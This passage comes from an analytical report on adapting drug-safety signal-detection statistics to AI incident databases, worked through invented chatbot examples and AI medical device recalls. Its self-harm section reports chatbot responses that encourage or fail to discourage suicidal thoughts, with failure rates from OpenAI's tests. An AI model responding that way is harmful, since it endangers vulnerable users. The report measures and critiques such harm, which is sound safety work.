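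For each pair, the model then calculates the probability that the pair belongs to each group and weights the two estimates by those probabilities. Analysts usually summarise the result with the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), which is the shrunken ratio, and EB05, the 5th percentile of the estimated distribution of the true ratio. Under the model, the true ratio has a 95% chance of being above EB05.

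Dame and colleagues list the usual starting values for the computer's search. One distribution is broad, with an average ratio of 2, and the other is narrower, with an average of 0.5. One-third of pairs belong to the broad distribution. A real analysis would replace these values with fitted ones, but they are enough to show how the model behaves.

| Observed reports | Expected reports | Raw ratio | Ratio with halves added | EBGM | EB05 |
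|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 168 | about 500 | about 420 |
| 30 (Chatbot A) | 12 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The single report loses nearly all of its apparent strength, and its EB05 is well below 1. The ratio for 100 reports also falls, because the added half a report is large relative to an expected count of 0.1, but the ratio is still very large.

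Shrinkage can be too strong. Tan and colleagues applied a more flexible model related to DuMouchel's to reports on opioids. For oxycodone and developmental delay, the FDA's database had 3,831 reports where about 42 were expected, a ratio of 91. The model reduced the ratio to less than 25. They present this reduction as protection against inflated ratios, but with thousands of reports, chance is not a plausible explanation for the excess. Publicity or duplicate reports might explain it, but shrinkage is not designed to correct for either. An analyst should publish the raw counts next to the shrunken ratio.

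### The usual thresholds

In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) proposed that a pair needs at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4 to count as a signal. They tested these criteria on the UK's Yellow Card database of suspected side effects. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* lists these criteria and the usual thresholds for the other measures. The ROR's lower limit must be above 1, with at least three reports, although some analysts require five. IC025 must be above 0, and EB05 must be at least 2.

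The last column of the next table shows the results when every count in the invented example is divided by ten, so that Chatbot A has 20 reports, three of them about self-harm.

| Measure | Usual threshold | Chatbot A | A tenth of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of the harm | at least 3 | 30 | 3 |
| PRR | at least 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Chi-squared | at least 4 | 32 | 3.2 |
| ROR, lower limit | above 1 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
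| IC025 | above 0 | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| EB05, with the starting values above | at least 2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

Chatbot A passes every test except the strictest. An EB05 of 1.7 means that reports of self-harm are very probably more frequent than expected, but perhaps not twice as frequent. Fitted values could raise or lower this figure. In the smaller database, the shares are identical, but the evidence is too weak to pass any test except the PRR and the minimum number of reports.

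AI incident databases are closer to the smaller version. After cleaning the data, Mengesha and colleagues had six individual cases from 2025 in which the AI Incident Database linked chatbots to self-harm. If those six were divided equally among three products, none would reach the minimum of three reports. Reading every case in such a small collection is usually more informative than calculating ratios.

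The choice of threshold can matter more than the formula. In reports from the World Health Organization's database, the flexible model that Tan and colleagues used flagged all ten of the mental health problems they examined for codeine, whereas DuMouchel's model flagged six. The flexible model's rule required the 5th percentile to exceed only 1.001, while the rule for DuMouchel's required it to exceed 2. Li and colleagues saw a similar spread among their 50 drugs, of which 47 passed on the unadjusted ROR, 40 on the IC and 32 on EB05. A low threshold makes sense where checking a signal takes little work and missing one could lead to deaths, as with self-harm. The analyst should set the threshold before seeing the results.

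### What counts as one product

For drugs, the natural unit of comparison is the active ingredient. Li and colleagues merged brand names, misspellings and different salts of the same substance before counting. AI products have no equally obvious unit. One model can run inside many apps, one app can switch between several models, and developers update both.

Choosing whether to combine a chatbot's versions can create or hide a signal. Suppose Chatbot A's 200 reports are split equally between two versions, with five reports of self-harm for the old version and 25 for the new one. The old version's share is 5%, the same as for other chatbots, while the new version's is 25%, a PRR of 5.0. The combined PRR of 3.0 makes the old version look worse than it is and the new version look better.

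Splitting too finely has the opposite problem. Suppose Chatbot A had ten versions, each with 20 reports, including three about self-harm. Each version would have a PRR of 3.0 against the other chatbots, but the lower limit of each ROR would fall just below 1, so no row of the table would show the signal that was clear for the product as a whole.

Whether to compare models or apps depends on where the suspected fault is. A fault from a model's training could appear in any app that uses the model, whereas a missing age check would affect only the app without one. When the cause is unknown, an analyst can make one table by model and another by app. A report that names both should appear once in each table. *Introduction to openEBGM* (2026), a guide to free software for DuMouchel's method, recommends calculating totals from unique reports, because one report can mention several products or harms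 and would otherwise count several times.

### Which systems to compare

A PRR depends as much on the comparison group as on the product. Suppose the invented database also contains 8,200 reports about self-driving cars, facial recognition and other systems that produce no reports of self-harm. If these are added to the comparison group, only 90 of its 10,000 reports are about self-harm, and Chatbot A's PRR rises from 3.0 to 16.7. An ordinary chatbot with 10 self-harm reports out of 200 would have a PRR of about 4.5. The ratio would mostly reflect the fact that people talk about their feelings with chatbots and not with the added systems.

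Drug researchers call this problem confounding by indication, meaning that the reason for taking a drug is itself linked to the reported harm. Evans and colleagues found 481 signals for 15 newly marketed drugs and judged that 13% of the signals probably reflected the underlying disease. Li and colleagues excluded drugs used to diagnose or treat diabetes insipidus, since reports naming those drugs would often mention the disorder for that reason alone. The rhabdomyolysis study recommends comparing a drug only with others used for the same condition.

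For AI, this means comparing systems that similar people use for similar purposes. A companion app, which offers users a simulated friend or partner, may attract lonelier users than a coding assistant does, in which case other companion apps are a fairer comparison. But if all companion apps share a dangerous feature, such as agreeing with whatever the user says, each will look normal beside the others. An analyst should therefore compare a companion app with both general chatbots and other companion apps. If it stands out only from the chatbots, the cause could be its users or a feature common to companion apps, and reading the cases may help to tell which. Comparing apps built on the same model raises the same problem, because a fault in the model can affect all of them.

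The reports should also come from the same period and the same kind of source. Tan and colleagues found a signal for drug dependence with the opioid pentazocine in the World Health Organization's database but not in the FDA's. They could limit the FDA's reports to about ten years but had to use the WHO's for all years, and they suggest that differences in period, population and reporting rules may explain such discrepancies. In AI databases, comparing a chatbot released in 2026 with reports from 2023 would mix differences between products with changes in what journalists cover. Analysts can reduce this problem by stratifying, which means calculating expected counts separately for each period or type of source and then adding them up.

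### How one product can hide another's signal

Reports about one product can raise the baseline enough to hide a real signal in another, which is known as masking. Suppose the other chatbots in the invented example include Chatbot B, which has 600 reports, 30 of them about self-harm. After a widely publicised lawsuit, B receives 400 more, all about self-harm.

| | Reports | About self-harm | Share |
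|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Chatbot B | 1,000 | 430 | 43% |
| Remaining chatbots | 1,200 | 60 | 5% |

The comparison group for Chatbot A now has 2,200 reports, of which 490, or 22%, are about self-harm. Chatbot A's PRR falls from 3.0 to 0.67, so self-harm now appears under-reported for Chatbot A even though nothing about the product has changed. Removing Chatbot B from the comparison group brings the PRR back to 3.0.

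Reports about one harm can also hide a signal for another harm in the same product. If Chatbot A received 400 complaints about leaked conversations, its self-harm reports would make up 30 of 600, or 5%, and its PRR would fall to 1.0. Removing other products from the table would not help, because the dilution occurs in Chatbot A's own row. The analyst has to exclude complaints about leaked conversations for every product and recalculate the shares. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* lists "competition bias", a general name for such effects, among the distortions that can affect both the PRR and the ROR.

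Shrinkage corrects for small numbers but not for an inflated baseline, so it does not solve masking. The practical remedy is to repeat the analysis without the products and events that dominate the reports. This is especially important for AI medical devices, since two products supplied most of the reports that Babic and colleagues compiled. Any signal that appears or disappears when an analyst removes those two products needs a closer look.

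### How finely to divide harms

Categories that are too broad dilute a signal. If an analyst counts self-harm under psychological harm, Chatbot A might have 50 psychological harm reports out of 200, while the other chatbots have 450 out of 1,800. Both shares are 25%, so the PRR is 1.0 even if self-harm makes up a larger share of Chatbot A's reports. Categories that are too narrow leave most cells of the table with one report or none. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, which would produce few full matches and many partial ones, such as reports about adults or about teenagers who survived. They treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the definition may be too narrow.

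Drug-safety databases share a medical dictionary, MedDRA, which arranges events in several levels, from specific terms to broad groups. But the dictionary still limits which questions an analyst can study. For example, Li and colleagues could not separate one main form of diabetes insipidus from the general term because the public data do not record it separately.

Several competing schemes classify AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe one from MIT with seven domains and 24 subdomains, and others that classify harms or technical causes. The AI Incident Database hosts several, but in practice none covers the whole database. Schemes also become outdated. For example, a list of technologies drawn up before today's language models would put most recent incidents under "other". An analyst who wants to compare years has to recode the older reports whenever the categories change.

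Analysts can use broad and narrow categories together. Dame and colleagues fit one model to each group of related side effects, so that the estimate for a rare event also uses data on similar ones. An AI analyst might similarly group suicide, attempted suicide and encouragement of self-harm while keeping a separate count for each. Whatever categories analysts use, they should define them before calculating anything, because trying ten definitions of self-harm and reporting only the one with the highest PRR amounts to running ten tests and reporting one.

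### Thousands of pairs at once

The same problem arises on a larger scale when a computer screens a whole database. Fifty AI products and 24 types of harm make 1,200 pairs. If there were no real differences, and every pair had enough reports for the usual formula to work, about 2.5% of RORs would still have a lower limit above 1, giving about 30 false alarms. Tan and colleagues warn that because the PRR and ROR treat each pair separately, too many of the pairs they flag can be false alarms.

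Bate and colleagues described how filtering by severity and novelty shortened such a list to a number that experts could examine. In one quarterly update, 1,004 pairs of drugs and reactions passed their statistical threshold. Of these, 307 involved potentially serious reactions, and 53 of those involved new drugs. Only 12 of the 53 were missing from the reference works the team consulted. An analyst of AI incidents could apply similar filters, although no standard reference lists the known harms of each chatbot.

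Statistical corrections can reduce the list before anyone reads the reports. Dame and colleagues use a permutation test, which reshuffles the database to estimate how large a ratio chance alone can produce. The test keeps each report's harms together, because they often occur together, but assigns them to products at random, which breaks any real link between product and harm. It records the largest ratio in the reshuffled table and repeats the process thousands of times. A ratio from the original data that is larger than nearly all of these maximums is hard to attribute to chance, even after a search of the entire table.

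Another approach is to require several methods to agree. In *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, a study of heart and kidney drugs, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2026) accepted a signal only if it passed the thresholds for the PRR, ROR, IC and EB05. Chatbot A would fail this test with the illustrative values above. Requiring all four removes many weak signals, but the four results are not independent evidence because every measure uses the same reports. A campaign that triples the reports of one harm in one product raises all four measures.

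## How often disproportionality signals turn out to be right

Screening a database for disproportionality produces a list of products paired with harms, and some of those pairs are false alarms. Drug safety researchers have estimated how many by running the calculations on reference sets, which contain both established side effects and pairs of drugs and events that almost certainly have no link.

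### Tests on known side effects

*Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) used 165 drug-event pairs that are real side effects and 234 that are not. The pairs cover 181 drugs and four serious events: heart attack, acute kidney injury, acute liver injury and gastrointestinal bleeding. The study calculated reporting odds ratios (RORs) from the World Health Organization's database, which held more than 21 million reports by the end of 2019. A pair was flagged if it had at least three reports and the lower limit of its ROR was at least 1.

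| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real side effects | 106 | 59 | 165 |
| False pairs | 17 | 217 | 234 |

Sensitivity is the share of real side effects that a method flags, here 106 of 165, or 64%. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged pairs that are real, here 106 of 123, or 86%. Rave Harpaz and colleagues tested the same pairs in 2013 on the FDA's database. According to Khouri and colleagues, those results were worse overall, possibly because the database held only about five million reports.

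The positive predictive value would be much lower than 86% in routine screening, because 41% of the pairs in the reference set were real side effects, while most pairs in a whole database are unrelated. Suppose 60 of the 1,200 pairs in the earlier example of 50 AI products and 24 harms are real. With the error rates in the table, screening would flag about 39 of those 60 and 83 of the other 1,140, so the positive predictive value would be 32%. If only 12 were real, it would be about 8%.

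Accuracy figures also depend on what researchers count as a correct signal. *Mining and evaluation of security alert signals of neuroprotective agents* reports a sensitivity of 1.00 for the ROR, but it tested the ROR against another disproportionality measure calculated from the same reports. The score means that the ROR flagged every drug-reaction pair that the other measure flagged, which isn't evidence that the drugs cause those reactions.

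### Detecting side effects before the warning

Well-known side effects make a poor test of whether a method can find new ones, because publicity about a side effect can change both prescribing and reporting. Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014) therefore built a reference set from safety warnings and other side-effect information that the FDA added to drug labels in 2013, described in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*. They started with 975 label changes and used ten rules to remove unsuitable ones, such as reactions already mentioned on an earlier label or too vague to search for. After they merged related events, 62 side effects remained. For negative examples, they randomly paired the same drugs and events and kept 75 combinations that the drugs' labels did not list.

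They then calculated the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), the shrunken ratio, from the reports the FDA held at the end of each earlier year. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen real side effect scores higher than a randomly chosen false pair. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.81 with all reports up to the third quarter of 2013, 0.77 with those up to the end of 2011, and 0.70 with those up to the end of 2007. About five years before the label changes, the reports already contained some useful information, but far from enough to identify the side effects reliably.

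A method can rank pairs fairly well and still miss most of the real ones at a given threshold. Even with all the reports, the median EBGM of the real side effects was only 1.65, so at least half of them would have failed the common requirement that EB05, the cautious lower estimate, be at least 2.

Harpaz and colleagues point out that the FDA's internal investigations can begin up to two years before a label change, so a method that flags a drug a year before the change may still be later than the agency. Spontaneous reports are also among the evidence behind label changes, so the reference set is not fully independent of the data it tests.

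The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) states that disproportionality methods have detected many side effects before other methods in use, but that this does not hold for every type of side effect. In one comparison, an automated method flagged 87% of the reference signals that had more than three reports, on average 15.8 months before a drug-safety committee investigated them. That lead is easier to see in hindsight, because reviewers at the time would have received the real signals mixed with false ones and would have had to check them all.

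### Thresholds and other choices

The most extensive comparisons of methods came from PROTECT, a five-year European research project on the safety of medicines. *Good Signal Detection Practices* (Wisniewski, Bate and colleagues, 2016) summarised the project's work on signals in 39 recommendations. One of the underlying studies, *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases* (Candore, Juhlin and colleagues, 2015), compiled the known side effects of 220 products. It tested 15 detection rules, based on five disproportionality measures, in four company databases, one national database and two international ones.

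No rule was best everywhere. The choice of threshold had a large effect on achievable performance, and the choice of measure had little. A low threshold produces more false alarms than reviewers can handle, and a high one delays or prevents detection. The European Medicines Agency recommends limiting false alarms by requiring more reports instead of a higher ratio, because a medicine that raises a risk only slightly may never reach a high ratio.

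Candore and colleagues also found that precision fell the longer a product had been on the market, whichever method they used. A likely reason is that real side effects tend to emerge early, so a larger share of later alarms are false.

The choice of which reports to include also matters. Khouri and colleagues repeated their ROR analysis in seven versions that they did not expect to reflect real differences in risk.

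| Version of the analysis | Real side effects missed (of 165) | False pairs flagged (of 234) |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs named as suspects | 59 | 17 |
| US reports only | 60 | 16 |
| Reports by health professionals only | 71 | 14 |
| Comparison only with drugs of the same therapeutic class | 86 | 39 |
| Serious cases only | 73 | 13 |
| First five years after approval only | 99 | 8 |
| Suspects plus other drugs the patient was taking | 40 | 88 |

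Almost 60% of all pairs were positive in some versions and negative in others, so a researcher who ran several versions and published one could often choose which result to report. Only 37 of the 165 real side effects were positive in all seven versions.

But the number of positive versions is informative. Its median was five of seven for real side effects and zero for false pairs. For pairs near the threshold, the estimated probability of a real side effect ranged from about 30% to 80%, depending on how many versions were positive. Those percentages apply only to this reference set, but the approach is easy to copy.

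Comparing drugs within therapeutic classes is a usual remedy for confounding by indication, but here it surprisingly increased both misses and false alarms. Drugs in the same class often share side effects, which would explain the additional misses but not the additional false alarms. For AI, this is another reason to compare a companion app with general chatbots as well as with other companion apps.

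### Where false signals come from

The European Medicines Agency lists several reasons why reports about a medicine can increase without any new danger, including publicity about unfounded safety concerns, support programmes that prompt patients to report, clusters of cases in the scientific literature, and duplicate reports. Drug-safety specialists call prompted reports "stimulated".

Lawsuits can stimulate reports in the same way, and they affect AI databases more directly. The AI Incident Database accepts court filings, so a law firm that files ten similar complaints against one developer may create ten records of the same harm. One check is to recalculate the ratio using only reports from before the publicity began. If the signal remains, publicity did not create it, but if it disappears, the result is ambiguous because the harm may have been just as common before anyone recognised it.

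Confounding occurs when a product's users differ from other users in a way that affects the harm. In this invented example, self-harm makes up 20% of teenagers' reports and 2.5% of adults' reports for every chatbot, but teenagers file a much larger share of Chatbot A's reports.

| | Teenagers' reports | About self-harm | Adults' reports | About self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 120 | 24 | 80 | 2 |
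| All other chatbots | 280 | 56 | 1,520 | 38 |

Overall, self-harm makes up 13% of Chatbot A's reports and 5.2% of the others', a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 2.5. With 26 reports and a chi-squared of about 19, Chatbot A easily meets the usual criteria for a signal. Within each age group, the PRR is 1.0. The signal reflects the ages of Chatbot A's users, although a developer with so many teenage users may still need to protect them better.

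Analysing each group separately removes this kind of false signal. The European Medicines Agency's *PROTECT* (2016) reports that subgrouping by age, country and continent improved precision the most. But according to the agency's guideline, small databases may not benefit because their subgroups contain too few reports. AI incident databases are likely to have this problem.

Duplicate reports distort signals most when reports are scarce. Suppose a chatbot has 20 reports, three of them about self-harm, while self-harm makes up 5% of other chatbots' reports. The PRR is 3.0. If two of the three self-harm reports describe the same person, removing the duplicate leaves two self-harm reports out of 19. The PRR falls to 2.1, and the chatbot no longer meets the three-report minimum.

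### Weak analyses in medical journals

The FDA publishes much of its drug-report data, so anyone with a computer can run a disproportionality analysis. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes a remarkable increase in such publications, mostly from universities. Most never get regulators' attention or support from later research. Their findings aren't necessarily false, since often nobody has tested them, but publication is weak evidence that a signal is real.

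The review's main complaint is "spin", meaning that researchers claim more than their results show. Some claim that a drug causes a reaction, calculate how often the reaction occurs or rank drugs by risk, but a disproportionality analysis can't support any of these. The review warns that this habit, which another critic called "pharmacovigilance syndrome", can cause unjustified alarm. Even cautious researchers may use words that suggest more than they found. For instance, Lin and colleagues call a signal "confirmed" when it passes their four statistical tests.

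Many of these analyses also lack a clinical review of the cases. A reviewer needs the reporter's narrative to judge, for example, whether the symptoms began before the patient took the drug. The FDA's public drug data omit the narratives to protect patients' privacy, and researchers may have to request them under freedom-of-information law.

In response, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) published the READUS-PV guideline in *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection*. It makes 14 recommendations on what a paper should report, plus four for the abstract. Its developers cite a figure that almost 75% of published studies contain some kind of spin. The guideline helps readers see and repeat what researchers did, but it is not a tool for deciding whether a signal is true. An analysis of distorted data is misleading even if it is fully reported. Khouri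 and colleagues recommend that researchers also register their plan before the analysis and publish a set of alternative analyses instead of a single result.

### What carries over to AI

There appears to be no published disproportionality analysis of an AI incident database, and so no measurement of how often such signals would be right. The accuracy figures for drugs can't be used instead, because Candore and colleagues found that a method's absolute performance was specific to each database, even though all seven databases they studied contained the same kind of report.

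Some of these findings should also hold for AI incidents. The formulas use the same four counts whether the product is a drug or a chatbot, so the threshold is likely to matter more than the choice between the PRR and the ROR. Analysts of AI incidents could also copy the practice of running several versions of the analysis. One version might count by app and another by model, while others leave out the most reported product or use only incidents from before a major lawsuit. A signal that appears in nearly all versions deserves attention before one that depends on a single choice.

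Sensitivity is likely to be lower for AI than for drugs. When Khouri and colleagues used only reports from a drug's first five years, 52% of the pairs had no usable ROR, and the analysis missed 60% of the real side effects, even though the database held millions of reports. Developers may replace a chatbot version within months, and the AI Incident Database has fewer than 2,000 incidents across all products.

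Signals may be especially unreliable for common harms. In *An MCEM Framework for Drug Safety Signal Detection and Combination*, the FDA's usual shrinkage method had an AUC of 0.69 for acute kidney failure but only 0.58 for heart attack, little better than guessing, probably because many people have heart attacks whatever drugs they take. Depression and fraud are also common without AI, so signals for them may be similarly weak.

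Most entries in AI incident databases are based on public news stories and court filings, so an analyst can read the cases behind a signal without a special request. This is an advantage over the FDA's public drug data.

### A reference set of known AI harms

To measure how often signals about AI systems are right, researchers would need a reference set of harms that particular systems are known to cause. Each entry would name the product, version, harm and date the link became public. Proof of the link should come from outside the incident reports, for example from a controlled test, a regulator's investigation or a developer's admission of a fault. If researchers included a harm because many people had reported it, any method that counts reports would score well against the set.

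False pairs would be harder to establish. Harpaz and colleagues could look up a drug's label, but chatbots have none, and a lack of evidence may mean only that nobody has looked. The false pairs also have to be plausible, because pairs that are easy to reject, such as a music generator and wrongful arrest, would inflate the measured accuracy of any method. Using the same products and harms for the real and false pairs, as Harpaz and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

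To test for early detection, researchers would also have to reconstruct what the database contained on past dates. They would need the date each report was added as well as the date of the event. A test that sorted reports by event date could treat reports as available years before they were added.

The set would need to be reasonably large. A measured sensitivity of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points with 62 known harms, as in the drug set, and about 22 points with 20 harms. A single public set for AI could support many studies, as shared sets do in drug safety. *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, a review of methods for electronic health records, found that 15 of 25 performance studies used datasets from three main projects.

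### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls of AI medical devices provide the closest evidence so far, because a recall is an action taken outside the reporting system. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 43 had been recalled, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. The researchers searched for each device in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, and in the safety notices where manufacturers announce corrective actions, which came from the regulators of 18 European countries.

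| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 826 | 22 | 2.7% | 2–4% |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 | 16.7% | 8–32% |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 | 28.0% | 14–48% |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 50.0% | 28–72% |

The intervals, calculated from the counts, are wide because the groups are small, but devices in either source were clearly more likely to have been recalled than devices in neither. Treating any report or notice as an alarm would have flagged 21 of the 43 recalled devices, a sensitivity of 49%. Of the 77 devices flagged, 27% were recalled. The other 22 recalled devices appeared in neither source, so the absence of reports about an AI device is weak evidence that it is safe.

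Ren and colleagues also compared how quickly devices were recalled, using hazard ratios adjusted for other device features. Compared with devices in neither source, devices with only European notices had a hazard ratio of 4.28 (95% interval 1.01 to 13.10), and devices in both sources had a hazard ratio of 2.77 (0.87 to 14.28). The data are therefore compatible with anything from almost no difference to a very large one.

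The study does not show that reports predict recalls, because it counted any report or notice published up to the end of August 2024, even if it came after the recall. Attention to a recall may have prompted some reports, and a European notice may even announce the same corrective action as the US recall. Heavy use could also lead to both reports and recalls, since a widely used device produces more reports and gives its manufacturer more chances to discover a fault.

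The study also doesn't test disproportionality, because a single report was enough to place a device in the MAUDE group. Some of the faults may have been unrelated to AI, since 29 of the 43 recalled devices combined software with hardware. A stricter test would use only reports the FDA received before each recall and compare the recalled device with similar ones that had been on sale for the same length of time. At most 14 of the recalled devices in this dataset had any MAUDE reports to use in such a test.

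## Estimating harm when usage is unknown

Time on the market is a crude substitute for usage, but for many AI systems outsiders have little else. Without usage figures, an analyst can compare shares of reports but not rates of harm, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Adding users to the chatbot table

In the earlier invented example, Chatbot A had 200 reports, 30 of them about self-harm. The other chatbots had 1,800 reports, 90 of them about self-harm, so Chatbot A's proportional reporting ratio (PRR) was 3.0. The next table adds user counts and a new product, Chatbot C, which has 1,800 reports of its own, 90 of them about self-harm.

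| | Users | Self-harm reports per million users | All reports per million users | Self-harm share | PRR against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 100 million | 0.30 | 2.0 | 15% | 3.0 |
| Chatbot C | 100 million | 0.90 | 18.0 | 5% | 1.0 |
| Others | 300 million | 0.30 | 6.0 | 5% | – |

Chatbot A's users report self-harm exactly as often as the others' users do. Its PRR is 3.0 only because it draws fewer complaints about everything else. Chatbot C has three times as many reports per user of self-harm and of every other harm, yet its PRR is 1.0. The two measures are related as follows:

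ratio of self-harm reports per user = PRR × ratio of all reports per user

For Chatbot A this is 3.0 × (2.0 ÷ 6.0) = 1.0, and for Chatbot C it is 1.0 × (18.0 ÷ 6.0) = 3.0. A high PRR may still point to a specific fault, such as a missing safeguard. But without usage figures the second factor is unknown, and a stricter threshold or shrinkage does not provide it.

Rough usage data may be enough, though. Chatbot A has 30 of the 120 self-harm reports in the original table, or a quarter. Its users report self-harm more often than users of the other chatbots only if it has less than a quarter of all users. If an analyst knows that its share of users is between 5% and 10%, its rate of reports per user must be 3.0 to 6.3 times that of the other chatbots. If its share could be anywhere from 15% to 40%, the ratio could be from 1.9 down to 0.5, so the analyst can't tell which rate is higher.

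These are rates of reports, not of harm, so they also depend on how readily each product's users report. The comparison also depends on the unit. If Chatbot A's users each had twice as many conversations as other products' users, its rate per conversation would be half that of the others.

### A method for working with partial data

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to estimate whether an AI harm is becoming more or less common when no one publishes complete figures. The analyst first writes a question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" Writing the question forces the analyst to choose a denominator before looking for data.

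The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure in two successive periods, using the best available evidence from four tiers:

1. **Direct measurement** from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. **Proxies**, meaning partial sources that the analyst combines into an estimate.
3. **Expert judgement** about a plausible range, where no public figures support even a rough estimate.
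4. **Abstention**, where experts cannot agree or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. The harm recorded in incident databases serves mainly as a lower bound on true harm.

Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per unit of exposure, and the directions of the two trends determine the trajectory.

| | Harm per unit of exposure falls | Harm per unit of exposure rises |
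|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Escalating: investigate urgently |
| Exposure falls | Receding: continue the current approach | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |

A question is "unclassifiable" if the evidence is not enough to determine a direction. In the paper's calculations, a change of less than about 5% also counts as no clear direction.

The labels describe risk per use, so they can sound too reassuring. A harm labeled "mitigating" can still injure more people every year if usage grows fast enough. Mengesha and colleagues also warn that people could cite a "receding" or "unclassifiable" label as an excuse to do nothing.

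### Self-harm conversations with chatbots

The paper's main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a response that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | about 4 million | about 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
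| Implied share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

Harm grew more slowly than exposure, so the result is "mitigating", with a weight of 58.6%. An earlier version of the paper classified the same case as "escalating".

The exposure estimate uses a figure from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025): about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI published this share in October 2025, so using it for 2024 assumes it had not changed. The threefold growth is plausible. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, lists the weekly user numbers OpenAI has disclosed since 2023. Interpolating linearly between them gives an average of about 200 million weekly users in 2024 and 640 million in 2025, or about 3.2 times as many. These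 figures are worldwide, however, and US use may have grown more slowly.

To calculate the weight of 58.6%, the analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true figure has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. A computer then draws random values for the four quantities thousands of times and classifies each set. The resulting weight is not the probability that chatbots became safer, although it is easy to misread that way.

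Setting the factors to 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure gives a weight close to the published one. Harm per conversation then clearly falls in 82% of draws and clearly rises in 14%, while exposure nearly always rises. The method assigns only the difference between these two percentages, just under 70 points, to the trajectories and divides it in proportion to their draws. The mitigating trajectory receives 59% and the escalating trajectory 10%, and the remaining 31% is unclassifiable.

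This calculation is flawed because it draws harm and exposure independently, although Mengesha and colleagues computed harm by multiplying exposure by the share of harmful responses. Any error in the number of conversations affects both figures equally, so it should cancel out when one is divided by the other. Linking the draws while keeping the same factors raises the weight to about 80%.

That higher figure does not make the conclusion more reliable, because the fall in harm per conversation depends entirely on the two shares, which come from OpenAI's tests. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. If the real shares were 2% and 1%, there would have been 80,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 120,000 in 2025. The trend would be the same, but the 2025 total would be more than 30 times lower than the estimate based on the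 test shares.

OpenAI's other tests also give quite different failure rates. In automated tests on difficult self-harm conversations, the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model failed 23% of the time and the October version 9%. In a separate set of tests on self-harm intent, reported in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the same two versions failed 12.6% and 6.7% of the time. The newer version did better in all these tests, but none of them measures the share of real conversations that go wrong.

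OpenAI estimates that its additional safeguards and the October update reduced unsatisfactory responses about self-harm in real use by 65%. Timing is also a problem, because the update went live on 3 October, with only 90 days of 2025 left. If the share of harmful responses had stayed at 60% until then and dropped by 65% afterwards, the average for the year would have been about 16% lower than in 2024, not 44% lower. Harmful conversations would have risen from 2.4 million to about 6 million. With the same uncertainty factors and the paper's independent draws, the weight for "mitigating" would drop to about 15%, and about 76% would go to "unclassifiable". Model changes earlier in 2025 may also have lowered the share, but a test of two models doesn't measure how many conversations each one handled.

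The incident databases allow a rough check that does not depend on OpenAI's tests. After cleaning, the AI Incident Database had two individual self-harm cases from 2024 and six from 2025. Exposure also tripled, so the rate was 0.5 per million conversations in both years. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the change in the rate runs from an 82% fall to a tenfold rise. Press coverage also grew in 2025, and if it made cases more likely to be recorded, the actual risk could have fallen while the recorded rate stayed flat.

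The evidence best supports the view that exposure to such conversations rose sharply and that newer models did better on OpenAI's tests. It is still uncertain whether harm per conversation fell between the two years, and by how much.

### Cyberattacks and scams

The method works best when someone has to report the harm and someone else counts the exposure. Driverless cars come closest to meeting these conditions. US law requires reports of many crashes, and an industry association estimates the miles driven, so Mengesha and colleagues could give "mitigating" a weight of 91%. Neither harm nor exposure figures are usually available for deliberate attacks.

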